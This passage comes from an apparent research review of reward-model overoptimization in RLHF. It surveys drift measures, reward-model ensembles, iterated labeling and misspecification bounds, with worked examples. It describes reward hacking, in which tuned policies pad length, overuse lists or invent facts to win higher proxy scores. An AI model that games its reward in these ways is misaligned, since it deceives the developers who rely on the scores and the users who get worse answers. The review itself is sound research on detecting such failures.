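The task makes the disagreement hard to interpret. The reward models learned from general preference judgments and then scored answers to math problems, so they may have disagreed because they were poor judges of math. The difference in cosine distance was only about 0.012, and cosine distance was one of the measures that failed to identify hacked responses in Miao and colleagues' test.

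These problems don't affect the narrower point that distance from the average of the training data differs from distance from the data themselves. In a space with many features, the region around the average can be nearly empty, so a policy could move towards the average and away from every response that the judges compared. A measure like $U$ can't detect this gap either, because it summarizes the data by their spread in each direction.

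### Using the policy's own features

The features discussed so far come from a reward model that stays fixed while the policy changes. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) instead feeds the policy's internal state into the reward model. Its method, R2M, takes the policy's last-layer vectors for each token of the prompt and response. An attention layer combines them with the reward model's own feature vector, and the scoring layer computes the reward from the result. The policy's vectors gain influence during training.

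After each policy update, R2M also updates the reward model's attention and scoring layers, leaving the rest fixed. This needs no new judgments. For each prompt, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses and trains the reward model to score the higher one above the lower. An additional term spreads out a group's scores when they are nearly equal.

The updates are essential. The original reward model ranked 72.3% of UltraFeedback test pairs correctly. Adding the policy's vectors without training lowered this to 68.3% with a Qwen2.5 policy and 69.2% with a Llama 3 policy. After training, accuracy was 77.4% with the Qwen2.5 policy and 78.6% with the Llama 3 policy.

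The tuned policies improved too. With Llama 3, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 28.4% to 34.5%. Updating only the scoring layer, without the policy's vectors, gave 31.0%, so both parts of the method seem to help. Replacing the vectors with random noise lowered the win rate to 25.4%.

R2M adapts the reward model to drift but doesn't measure it, so a developer would need another way to tell whether the adaptation had worked. The accuracy figures come from a fixed test set, not from the tuned policy's responses. Huang, Xia and colleagues report that R2M's policies moved further from the reference in KL but performed better.

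Because R2M learns from the reward model's own rankings, it can also reinforce existing errors. In Drift B, an overrated output would have the highest score in any group containing it. R2M would label it the preferred response and train the reward model to score it further above the others.

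## The case for checking the reward model directly

Every measure so far needs an extra assumption to get from drift to reward error, such as one about the error's variance or the contents of the reward class. A developer can avoid these assumptions by measuring the error directly. This involves sampling responses from the current policy, having people or a stronger model judge them, and comparing the judgments with the reward model's scores. On this view, drift doesn't matter as long as the reward model still scores the policy's outputs correctly.

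This check gets Drift A right, because the reward model is as accurate with the harmless phrasing as without it. It also needs few samples. On 400 judged pairs of the policy's own responses, a ranking accuracy of 70% has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points, regardless of the reward model's size. Accuracy on a standard benchmark is a poor substitute. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) conclude in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, that many reward models still generalize unreliably to unfamiliar problems, and that benchmark accuracy may not match performance in use.

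Ranking accuracy doesn't show whether the reward model has begun to overrate the policy as a whole. To check this, judges can compare the tuned policy's responses with the reference policy's. Suppose the reward model scores the tuned response 2 points higher in every pair. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap predicts an 88% win rate. If judges prefer the tuned response only 60% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 0.4 points, the reward model overstates the gain by about 1.6 points.

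### Disagreement among reward models

An easier check, which needs no new judgments, is to train several reward models on the same data with different random seeds and measure how much they happen to disagree about the policy's outputs, rather than search for the largest possible disagreement between reward functions that fit the data. The training data force the models to score familiar responses similarly, but scores for unfamiliar responses depend more on each model's random starting point.

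Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested this with five small reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. They combined the five models' scores by taking the average, the lowest, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. In some experiments, they flipped 25% of the training labels to imitate disagreement among human judges.

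With best-of-n sampling up to $n$ = 12,500, ensembles raised the final gold reward by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones, compared with the average single member. Plain averaging still led to overoptimization when labels were noisy, but the two cautious methods did not. With PPO, the cautious methods reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 prevented it. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered performance.

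Disagreement also rose as the policy drifted. When Coste and colleagues trained against the ensemble's average score, the variance among its members grew almost threefold with clean labels and about 2.5-fold with noisy ones. Penalizing the variance limited the increase with noisy labels to about 20%. The remaining error may still have been large, because a policy trained to avoid disagreement can move towards errors that every member makes.

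### Errors that every member shares

The reward models in an ensemble usually start from the same pretrained language model, which makes them more alike. For *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five T5 models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per size for each task.

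These reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out data from the training distribution, but their scores diverged on responses that one of them had picked by best-of-n. Reward models with a different pretraining seed scored the picks much lower than the model that had chosen them, while those with the same pretraining seed shared more of its overestimate. Agreement between reward models fell further during reinforcement learning, especially under a weak KL penalty.

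Ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds therefore worked better. In best-of-n summarization with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries they selected beat the starting policy's on 90% of prompts, compared with 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning seed and 85.3% for single reward models.

Even the more varied ensembles failed when every member had learned the same flaw. On a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data, but about half of the policy's answers after tuning. On summarization, the policy's summaries doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. When Eisenstein and colleagues instead trained for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

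They suggest that far from the training data, all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. For example, suppose five reward models add an average of 0.1 points per extra word, with a standard deviation of 0.01 among them. At 100 extra words, the average bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is only 1. Subtracting one standard deviation from the average still leaves a bonus of 0.09 points per word, however long the answer gets. Subtracting half the variance instead stops the growth only at 1,000 extra words.

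Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, make this limit precise. In their simplest case, each member's error is a shared part $c$ plus an independent part $u$ of its own. For $J$ members,

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the average}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

The shared part doesn't appear in the second formula. The table compares two five-member ensembles in which each member's error has a variance of 1. Its last row uses Afrin and Shihab's upper bound on how much the average score can overstate the quality of the selected response. The bound assumes light-tailed errors.

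| | No shared error | Shared error with variance 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected disagreement | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Variance of the average's error | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Bound on expected overstatement, best of 1,000 | 1.7 points | 4.1 points |

Adding members to the ensemble brings the first bound towards zero, but the second never falls below 3.7 points. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) derives a rate at which averaging an ensemble reduces reward hacking, but there too averaging can cancel only the errors that differ between members.

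Analyzing the scores alone cannot reveal an error that every member of the ensemble shares. Suppose every member gives lists an extra point. Lists might deserve the point, or every member might be overrating them. The scores are the same in both cases, so a developer needs outside evidence of quality to tell which is true.

Using models from different developers doesn't necessarily solve this. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports training a Qwen model on math problems using the average judgment of four evaluators: the model being trained and fixed models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on GSM8K rose at first, then fell while the ensemble's reward kept rising. Because the reward was a plain average, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty for disagreement would have helped.

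### New judgments in each round

Developers can also use fresh judgments to repair the reward model. In iterated RLHF, they collect judgments on the latest policy's responses, retrain the reward model, tune the policy again and repeat. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tests four rounds of this with a 410-million-parameter policy, reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters and a 7-billion-parameter gold model as the judge. Each round adds judgments on responses to 1,000 prompts.

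The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed with each round, but the gains were small after the third, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth. In the first round, gold reward fell below zero once KL exceeded about 200 nats. By the fourth round, gold reward stayed positive at high KL when each round restarted from the original policy.

Training the reward model on all the judgments collected so far worked best. The last reward model then had four times as much data as the first, so the improvement doesn't come only from the judgments being recent. But training on only the newest 1,000 prompts, the same amount of data as in the first round, also prevented the collapse at high KL. This is better evidence that judging the current policy's outputs matters.

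Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable choice. Policies that continued from the previous round's result often failed to recover once they had overoptimized, even with a retrained reward model. In the third and fourth rounds, their average gold reward never rose above zero. Detecting overoptimization late may therefore mean going back to an earlier version of the policy.

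The experiment also tracked the distance between rewards rather than between responses. Every 300 training steps, the policy answered 2,000 held-out prompts, and both reward models scored its answers. The researchers rescaled each set of scores to mean zero and variance one, then computed the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two sets. In every round, the MMD fell at first and then rose at high KL, most rapidly in the first round.

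This measure can detect differences among the highest scores that an average would hide, but it doesn't account for which response received which score. If gold scores are symmetric around their average, a proxy that mirrors each score around that average has the same distribution, so the MMD is zero even though the proxy ranks every pair wrongly. Rescaling also removes any overall inflation of the proxy's scores. And the measure requires a gold score for each response, which pairwise human judgments don't provide.

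### Reweighting old judgments

Ackermann and colleagues refit the reward model to the current policy without collecting new judgments. They keep the old pairs but multiply each pair's contribution to the training loss by

$$w(y_w,y_l) = \frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)\,\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

If the current policy is five times as likely as the reference to write each response in a pair, that pair gets a weight of 25. Here the density ratio helps correct for drift rather than detect it, because on average the weighted loss equals the loss on pairs from the current policy. The two are equal because a judge's preference between two given texts doesn't depend on which model wrote them.

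The table gives win rates against the datasets' reference responses, as judged by a gold reward model. The corrected runs refit the reward model twice.

| Policy and task | Ordinary training | With two refits |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summarization | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summarization | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summarization | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, summarization | 80.5% | 89.6% |
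| Pythia 1B, chatbot | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, chatbot | 66.1% | 69.5% |

Only the first row averages several runs. In a separate test where GPT-4.1 nano supplied the judgments and evaluated the result, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

The weights may account for little of this. Over a whole response, density ratios vary so much that a few pairs would dominate the loss, so the language-model experiments cap each ratio at 10 and then raise it to the power of 0.001. A pair that the current policy is a billion times more likely to produce then counts only 0.2% more than a pair whose probability hasn't changed, and a pair that is a billion times less likely counts 2% less.

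Powers up to 30 times larger, without the limit, gave similar win rates and no clear trend. The earlier ablation showed that resetting the KL penalty accounts for much of the gain. None of the ablations refits the reward model with equal weights, so it is unclear whether the reweighting itself matters.

Reweighting also can't supply information that the old judgments lack. If none of the judged pairs contains Drift B's overrated outputs, no choice of weights will correct their scores. Ackermann and colleagues' error bound shows the same limit, because it grows in proportion to the largest weight.

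### A running correlation with true reward

When a program can check answers, a developer can compare proxy and true reward on every response. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) did this in *Better Call Reward* while training Qwen3-8B with GRPO on yes-or-no legal questions. Their proxy was a handmade formula that rewarded citations, legal jargon and length. As a diagnostic, they computed the correlation between proxy and true reward over a sliding window of recent responses.

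The average proxy reward climbed from −0.5 to 1.7, but the rolling correlation stayed near zero and ended at −0.020. Accuracy on separate test questions fell from 50.0% to 7.2%, mostly because the share of responses with an answer in the required format fell from 90.0% to 10.9%. Responses had grown until they filled the 256-token limit, which may have cut off the answer at the end.

The near-zero correlation correctly indicated that the proxy did not track correctness. But it had been near zero from early on, so this run can't show whether a rolling correlation would detect when a good reward model stops tracking correctness. With a window of 128 responses, chance alone moves the correlation by about 0.09.

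The true reward also obscured most of the collapse because it scored a correct answer 1, a wrong one −1 and a missing one 0. On the test questions, its average fell only from about 0.10 to 0.035 while accuracy dropped by 43 percentage points. A correlation can't detect uniform overrating, because adding the same number of points to every proxy score leaves it unchanged.

### How many labels it takes

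For most open-ended tasks, no program can check the answers, and people may take days to judge them. Training can go wrong much faster. In Sahoo and Shenk's run, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50.0% to 33.3% in about 16 minutes, between steps 15 and 45. Human judgments would help only if training were paused until they were ready.

Rare failures also need many labels. If a share $p$ of the policy's responses contains a failure, a random sample of $n$ responses includes at least one with probability $1-(1-p)^n$. For a 95% chance, the sample must satisfy

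$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)},$$

which is roughly $3/p$.

| Failure rate | Labels for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Drift B's overrated outputs make up 1% of responses, so labeling 299 responses would probably reveal one. If judges recognize such a failure only 70% of the time, the same chance of finding one requires 427 labels. Repeating the 299-label check 30 times during a run takes 8,970 judgments, or about 300 hours at two minutes each.

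Seeing a failure is easier than measuring its effect. Drift B's average error is only one point, and an estimate of it from 300 responses would have a standard error of 0.57 points even if judges could assign exact true rewards. Drift B also hardly affects ranking accuracy, so a developer who wants to catch such cases should look at the individual pairs where the reward model was most confident and the judge disagreed.

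### Judges that make the same mistakes

A stronger model can supply labels quickly, but it may share the reward model's errors. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger T5 reward model trained on the same preference data, and with PaLM 2, which was not trained on those data. PaLM 2's judgments revealed more reward hacking. If the preference data favor long answers, a larger model trained on them can learn the same bias and fail to detect when a policy exploits it.

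A judge whose errors are independent of the ensemble's creates the opposite problem. Afrin and Shihab prove that random noise in the judge's scores looks the same as an error shared by the whole ensemble. If the ensemble has no shared error but the judge's noise has a variance of 0.5, the comparison shows a shared error with a variance of 0.5. They propose measuring the ensemble's errors against two judges whose own errors are independent of each other and of the ensemble's. The covariance between the two sets of measured errors excludes the judges' noise. They recommend judges that work differently, such as an exact checker and a language model, because two similar language models are likely to make related mistakes.

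### Choosing which outputs to label

Defenders of drift measures can reply that direct checks and drift measures work best together, because a drift measure can select the responses most worth labeling. In the feature-space example, the Mahalanobis test flagged 2% of Drift B's responses at its usual cutoff, and half of those were overrated. Labeling five flagged responses gives a 97% chance of finding at least one that is overrated, while random sampling takes 299 labels to reach a 95% chance.

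The same idea gives a more precise estimate of the average error. Suppose a developer labels 50 flagged and 50 unflagged responses, then weights the two averages by 2% and 98%. The standard error for Drift B is about 0.14 points, compared with 1.0 point from labeling 100 random responses. A false alarm does little damage when a drift measure is used to choose which responses to label. If the measure flags Drift A, a few labels are enough to show that the phrasing is harmless, whereas a penalty based on the measure would keep discouraging it.

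This works only if the flagged outputs are more likely to contain errors. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which choosing examples by ensemble disagreement did no better than choosing them at random, and estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to error. According to Eisenstein and colleagues, Gleave and Irving attributed this to all the ensemble members coming from the same pretrained model.

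The highest-scoring outputs are another natural choice for labeling, because selection concentrates overrated responses there. Gui and colleagues successfully predicted where best-of-n would fail using a method that also checked high-scoring responses against correct answers. In Drift B, almost all of the outputs in the top 1% of scores would be overrated. But if the overrated outputs had ordinary scores and features, neither method would find them, so some labels should still go to a random sample.

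## What happens when true preferences lie outside the reward model's class

Class-relative measures assume that the true reward belongs to the reward class. If it doesn't, a policy can get worse while these measures stay at zero. Density ratios still give a valid bound in that case, which is the main theoretical argument for keeping them.

### Splitting the true reward

Let $\bar r$ be the function in the reward class that comes closest to the true reward $r^\star$ on the judged responses, and let $b = r^\star - \bar r$ be the remainder. Write $\Delta[f]$ for the average of $f$ over the policy's responses minus its average over the judged responses. The change in a reward model's average error is then

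$$\Delta[\hat r - r^\star] \;=\; \Delta[\hat r - \bar r] \;-\; \Delta[b].$$

In the first term, both functions belong to the class, so a class-relative coefficient bounds the term and more judgments shrink it. Neither is true of the second term. Without further assumptions about $b$, only a density ratio limits it, through the same Cauchy-Schwarz argument as before:

$$\big|\Delta[b]\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\mu)\cdot \mathrm{Var}_\mu(b)}.$$

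The bound in Tang and colleagues covers both terms at once, so it doesn't require the true reward to lie in the class.

Sometimes the reward model has the right features but the wrong functional form. Suppose the true reward is $4x - x^2$, where $x$ is length in hundreds of words, and the class contains only straight lines. If the judged answers vary symmetrically around 100 words, the best line rises by 2 points per 100 words. If they vary symmetrically around 300 words, it falls by 2 points per 100 words. Refitting the reward model to the current policy, as Ackermann and colleagues do, helps here because the class contains a better line for the longer answers. Refitting can't help if the reward depends on something that doesn't affect the output of any function in the class.

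### A policy that invents facts

Suppose a reward model's features capture length and tone but not factual accuracy, and that an invented fact lowers the true reward by 4 points. In the judged data, 10% of responses contain an invented fact, regardless of their length and tone. After tuning, 60% do, while the distribution of length and tone is unchanged. For comparison, a second policy changes only how it writes dates, using a format that also appears in 10% of the judged responses.

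| | Invented facts | Date format |
|---|---|---|
| Share of responses, judged data to policy | 10% to 60% | 10% to 60% |
| Shift in average features | 0 | 0 |
| Change in share of feature outliers | none | none |
| Change in proxy reward | 0 | 0 |
| KL divergence | 0.75 nats | 0.75 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence | 2.78 | 2.78 |
| Change in true reward | −2 points | 0 |

Every measure computed from the features is the same as it would be with no drift, and so is the disagreement among an ensemble of reward models that share these features. The density ratio does reflect the invented facts, and its bound is exact because chi-squared is 2.78, the remainder has a variance of 1.44, and $\sqrt{2.78 \times 1.44}$ is 2 points. But KL and chi-squared have the same values for the harmless change of date format as for the invented facts.

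The ideal policy under a KL penalty multiplies each response's probability by a factor that depends only on its score. Responses with the same length and tone get the same score, so the share of them with invented facts stays the same. Best-of-N also preserves this share. If the reward model has also learned the average true reward at each length and tone, the difference between true reward and score averages zero under any policy that preserves these shares, and the missing feature does no extra damage.

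Gradient training of a neural network doesn't have to preserve those proportions. A policy rewarded for longer answers might add invented details because they are easier to produce than true ones. Its long answers would then be less accurate than those the judges compared. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) analyzes a similar failure, in which the learned reward combines true acceptability with a spurious feature. If the two are related differently in deployment than in the preference data, optimization can favor outputs that have the feature but aren't acceptable. Its appendix constructs a case where RLHF lowers the true acceptance rate even though the reward looked predictive in training.

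### Reward models with a known gap

Reward models and language-model judges sometimes miss factual errors. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives an example in which correcting a factual error raised a language-model judge's score by only 0.1, apparently because the judge gave more weight to detail. This is a single example, but experiments that changed the reward model provide similar evidence.

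*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF* (2023) describes a reward model that sometimes failed to detect hallucinations in answers about images. Its remedy kept the same preference data but gave the reward model accurate text descriptions of the images, both in training and in use, so that it had the information it needed to check an answer against the image.

A text-only reward model may also lack the knowledge to check a claim. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) argues that training data can contain highly rated responses whose facts the reward model can't verify, which teaches it to overrate unfamiliar claims. The paper proposes training the reward model on labeled responses sampled from the same pretrained model it is built on. Policies tuned against the resulting conservative reward models produced fewer false facts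 and at least as many true ones. A larger scoring layer alone would not have fixed the problem, because it came from the reward model's knowledge and training data.

Adding accuracy to the reward can expose other qualities it omits. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that rewarding only the share of claims that are correct leads to much shorter, less detailed answers, since one safe fact is easier to get right than fifty. If the reward also covered detail but not relevance, a model could answer every question with the same accurate, detailed Wikipedia article.

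### How a small remainder grows

Standard training can produce a large error even when the truth lies only slightly outside the model's class, as Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*. They study least-squares regression on numerical labels, which is simpler than learning from comparisons. They assume that some function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth on every input, and that the ratio of test density to training density never exceeds $C$.

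Even with unlimited data, least squares can have a mean squared error of nearly $C\varepsilon^2$ on the test distribution, although the class contains a function whose error there is at most $\varepsilon^2$. Their construction needs only two functions. With $\varepsilon = 0.02$ and $C = 400$, it works as follows:

- The good function is wrong by 0.02 everywhere, so its mean squared error is 0.0004.
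- The bad function is wrong by 0.4 on one input in 400 and exactly right elsewhere. Its mean squared error on the training distribution is also 0.0004.
- A tiny adjustment makes the bad function fit slightly better, so least squares chooses it.
- The test distribution contains only the inputs where the bad function is wrong. Its mean squared error there is 0.16, which is 400 times that of the good function.

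Amortila and colleagues call this misspecification amplification. Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares each function $f$ with every other function $g$, but only on inputs where the two differ by at least a threshold $\tau$:

$$\hat f = \arg\min_{f}\max_{g}\; \frac1n\sum_{i:\,|f(x_i)-g(x_i)|\ge\tau} \Big[(f(x_i)-y_i)^2-(g(x_i)-y_i)^2\Big].$$

With $\tau = 3\varepsilon = 0.06$, the two functions in the example differ by at least that much only where the bad one is wrong. Its slightly better predictions elsewhere no longer offset its large errors there, so the method doesn't choose it. In general, the method's mean squared error with unlimited data is at most $17\varepsilon^2$, whatever the density ratio, which is 0.0068 in the example.

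The density ratio still determines how much data the method needs, because the sampling error scales as $C/n$. A policy at a KL divergence of 10 nats from the training data has a maximum ratio of at least 22,000. In the worst case, a million labels are then as useful as about 45 labels on the policy's own outputs. Amortila and colleagues say that the method does not appear to be computationally tractable, so for now it mainly shows that amplification isn't inevitable.

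The result also depends on limiting the remainder at every input. If the remainder is small only on average over the training data, no method that picks a function from the class can avoid amplification, because the class might contain only the bad function.

### Coverage of features without coverage of responses

Amortila and colleagues also conclude from earlier lower bounds for reinforcement learning that amplification is unavoidable if the data cover the test distribution only in the class-relative sense. Even if the remainder is at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the error can be of the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{rel}}}$, where $C_{\mathrm{rel}}$ is a coefficient based on the growth in squared error.

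Suppose the reward is linear in warmth of tone, apart from a remainder of at most 0.1 points. Judges compare neutral responses (warmth 0) with slightly warm ones (warmth 0.1), while the tuned policy writes only very warm ones (warmth 1). The judgments show that the slightly warm responses are worth 0.1 points more. Warmth may be worth 1 point per unit, with no remainder, or it may be worth nothing, with the remainder accounting for the whole difference.

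The policy's responses are a full point better than neutral ones in the first case and no better in the second. More judgments on the same kinds of responses cannot show which case is true, so any estimate is off by at least half a point in one of them. The class-relative coefficient is finite because warmth varies in the judged data, but the density ratio is infinite because the judges never compared a very warm response. If the data included even a small share of the policy's responses, enough judgments would tell the two cases apart.

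### When only some inputs shift

The density ratio of a whole response can exaggerate the danger if most of the change is in something easy to learn. Simchowitz, Ajay and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Learning under Heterogeneous Distribution Shift*, study targets that are a sum $f(x)+g(y)$, where $x$ is a simple input and $y$ a complex one. Let $\nu_{xy}$ be the maximum density ratio for both inputs together and $\nu_y$ the ratio for $y$ alone. Their bound on the test error is

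$$2\,\big(\nu_{xy}\cdot \text{error in } f \;+\; \nu_y\cdot \text{total training error}\big),$$

whereas the usual bound is $\nu_{xy}$ times the total training error. (Both errors are mean squares, and the error in $f$ excludes any part that $g$ could make up for.) Least squares learns the simple part much faster than the complex part, so the large ratio multiplies a small error. Suppose $\nu_{xy}$ is 100, $\nu_y$ is 2, the total training error is 0.01 and the error in $f$ is 0.0001. The usual bound is 1, and theirs is 0.06.

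In experiments that included computer vision and imitation learning, neural networks were more robust to shifts in simple features than in complex ones. This suggests that a change in length should be less dangerous for a reward model than an equally large change in content.

The theorem, however, assumes that the true target belongs to the class and that the two inputs meet a condition on how they are related. A reward model without a feature for accuracy violates the first assumption. The idea of measuring the shift in one attribute at a time is still useful. If the remainder depends only on accuracy, the chi-squared divergence for accuracy alone is enough to bound its change. A policy could then adopt new phrasings without loosening the bound, as long as its answers stayed equally accurate. To use this bound, the developer has to know that accuracy is what the reward model is missing.

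### When a small density ratio isn't enough

For a single response, a bounded density ratio and a reward class that contains the truth are enough to learn the reward, given enough judgments. Over a series of decisions, the number of samples needed can be impractically large even when the corresponding conditions hold. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024) study how to estimate a policy's total reward from data that another policy collected. They construct problems with $H$ steps in which the maximum density ratio grows only as $H^3$ and the class has just two functions, one of them correct, yet any method needs a number of samples exponential in $H$. Ignoring constants, the ratio for 50 steps is about 125,000, but the number of samples needed is about $10^{15}$.

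The difficulty comes from situations to which every function in the class assigns the same values. If there are so many situations that each appears at most once in the data, a learner can do little better than merge those with identical values. In one of Jia and colleagues' examples, the policy leaves a merged group within two steps, but most of the data for that group come from a situation where the policy stays for another step. The merged model therefore predicts that the policy will stay much longer than it does. To estimate the policy's total reward, the learner has to find out what happens in later parts of the group, which the policy never reaches and which become exponentially rare in the data.

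Foster and colleagues (2022) had earlier proved a similar result, but with somewhat artificial data. Jia and colleagues show that the problem remains even with complete records of the data-collecting policy's behavior. The problem doesn't arise when a developer can sample a policy's responses and have each one judged as a whole, but it could arise for a model that uses tools over many steps if the developer tries to predict the results from old records instead of running the model.

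### Using a richer representation

One could respond to the invented-facts example by measuring drift in better features, such as those of the base language model before reward training. Image classification offers some evidence about this approach, because researchers there can choose what a model never learns to distinguish.

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, then tested whether its features could be used to detect pictures of dogs. Training had never required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, and the features of the two animals overlapped heavily. Mahalanobis distance ranked a dog as more unusual than a familiar image only 53.7% of the time, barely better than chance.

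In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) compared such features with those of DINOv2, a vision model pretrained on a wide range of images. They used datasets that each cover one domain, such as satellite photos or tissue samples, and held out a third of the classes. The table shows the share of unfamiliar images that each method missed when its threshold was set to accept 95% of familiar ones. All three methods measure distance to the nearest training images.

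| | Images from other domains | Held-out classes, same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Features fine-tuned on the dataset | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| DINOv2 features, no fine-tuning | 0.9% | 79.7% |
| DINOv2 filter, then fine-tuned features | 2.5% | 64.3% |

The richer features detected nearly all the images from other domains but did worse on new classes within the domain. Using both in turn kept most of the advantage on other domains but missed nearly two-thirds of the new classes. An answer with an invented fact is more like a new class than a new domain, since it has the same subject and style as a true answer. A base model's features might therefore reveal that a policy has switched languages but not that it has started inventing facts.

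Performance improves slowly as models get larger. Li, Lu and colleagues trained a classifier on labeled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the best result that any method using the same features could achieve. Even with the largest DINOv2 model, the classifier fell more than 5 percentage points short of perfect ranking on a hard test.

Even when the features contain the relevant information, a distance measure may give it too little weight. Restricting Mahalanobis distance to the most useful directions improved its ranking score by more than 10 percentage points on average, but the best directions for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection worse for others. A developer who doesn't know what will change therefore can't choose the directions in advance. Keeping every direction also brings back the original problem, because features rich enough to capture accuracy will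 probably capture the date format too.

### What a bottleneck discards

The information bottleneck in Miao and colleagues' InfoRM is designed to discard information from a representation, so it can remove things people care about if the recorded judgments don't reflect them.

In the invented-facts example, about 18% of randomly drawn pairs contain exactly one response with an invented fact. If judges rarely check facts and prefer the accurate response in only 60% of those pairs, knowing which response is accurate lowers the average Bradley-Terry loss by at most 0.004 per pair. The sample feature in the earlier bottleneck example carried a penalty of 0.1 per pair, so a similar feature for accuracy would not be worth keeping. If judges always preferred the accurate response, the reduction in loss could reach 0.125, and the feature might be worth keeping. People may care equally about accuracy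 in both cases, but their judgments reflect it only in the second.

Yang and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for classifiers. If every training image comes from one domain, and the features that identify the domain are independent of those that identify the class, an ideal bottleneck keeps no information about the domain. Real training compresses less completely, and they acknowledge that their experiments don't show the information is gone, since a detector can also fail to use information that is there. In a reward model, the risk of losing information is greatest for properties that hardly varied in the judged responses, such as honesty about tool use when none of those responses involved tools.

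### Combining features with a density ratio

One could measure drift using features for the part of the reward that the class can represent and a density ratio for the rest. Li, Lu and colleagues found no consistent improvement from combining feature distances with a classifier's confidence, but both came from the same features. A density ratio adds information because it comes from the policies' own probabilities.

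Adding the two bounds doesn't separate invented facts from date formats, because the second bound is the same for both. The combination is more useful for finding changes that the features don't explain. For features $\phi$, KL divergence splits exactly:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu) \;=\; \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\phi\,\|\,\mu_\phi) \;+\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid\phi)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot\mid\phi)\big)\big].$$

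The first term is the drift in the features, and the second is the drift among responses with the same features. With invented facts, the first term is zero and the second is 0.75 nats. If $\mu$ is the reference policy, the second term is zero for the ideal KL-penalized policy, because its density ratio depends only on the score. A large second term therefore means that tuning has changed something the reward model didn't reward. It doesn't show whether the change is harmful, but it gives a developer reason to compare responses with similar scores from before and after tuning.

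This works only with coarse features. A full vector of 4,096 numbers may be different for every response, which would make the second term zero whatever the policy does. One option is to use the score as the only feature and compare the distributions of scores for each prompt, which requires many samples per prompt.

### Putting a limit on the remainder

The last reply is to assume that the remainder is small. A developer could look for evidence of this by fitting a more flexible model to the same judgments and checking whether it predicts held-out choices better. *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback for Large Language Models Fine-Tuning* (2025) also uses a more flexible preference model, but to reduce the variance of a simpler reward model that may be misspecified. The final reward model still belongs to the simpler class, so it becomes more stable but can't represent preferences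 outside that class.

This kind of comparison can reveal a remainder but can't rule one out. If judges rarely notice invented facts, knowing a response's accuracy barely helps predict their choices, even with a perfect model. The comparison also covers only the judged responses. In the warmth example, a remainder of 0.1 points on those responses left a full point in doubt for the policy's responses.

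A limit that holds for every response is stronger, but it may be too loose to help. Without a feature for accuracy, the best constant compromise is 2 points too low for accurate answers and 2 points too high for those with invented facts. The average error could then change by as much as 4 points, which is the full penalty for an invented fact. Checking 100 of the policy's answers for accuracy would be far more informative, since it would estimate the 60% rate of invented facts with a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

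## Whether any measure gives warning before the reward model fails

Several drift measures rise in training runs that end in overoptimization, but researchers disagree about whether any of them gives early warning without false alarms. In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that KL is a poor alarm because it adds up every change in the policy's token probabilities, regardless of its meaning, and they favor signals from inside the policy or the reward model. Gao and colleagues found that true reward changes smoothly with KL as long as the training method stays the same. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from finished runs, where the researchers already knew when true reward had fallen.

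### What a fair test needs

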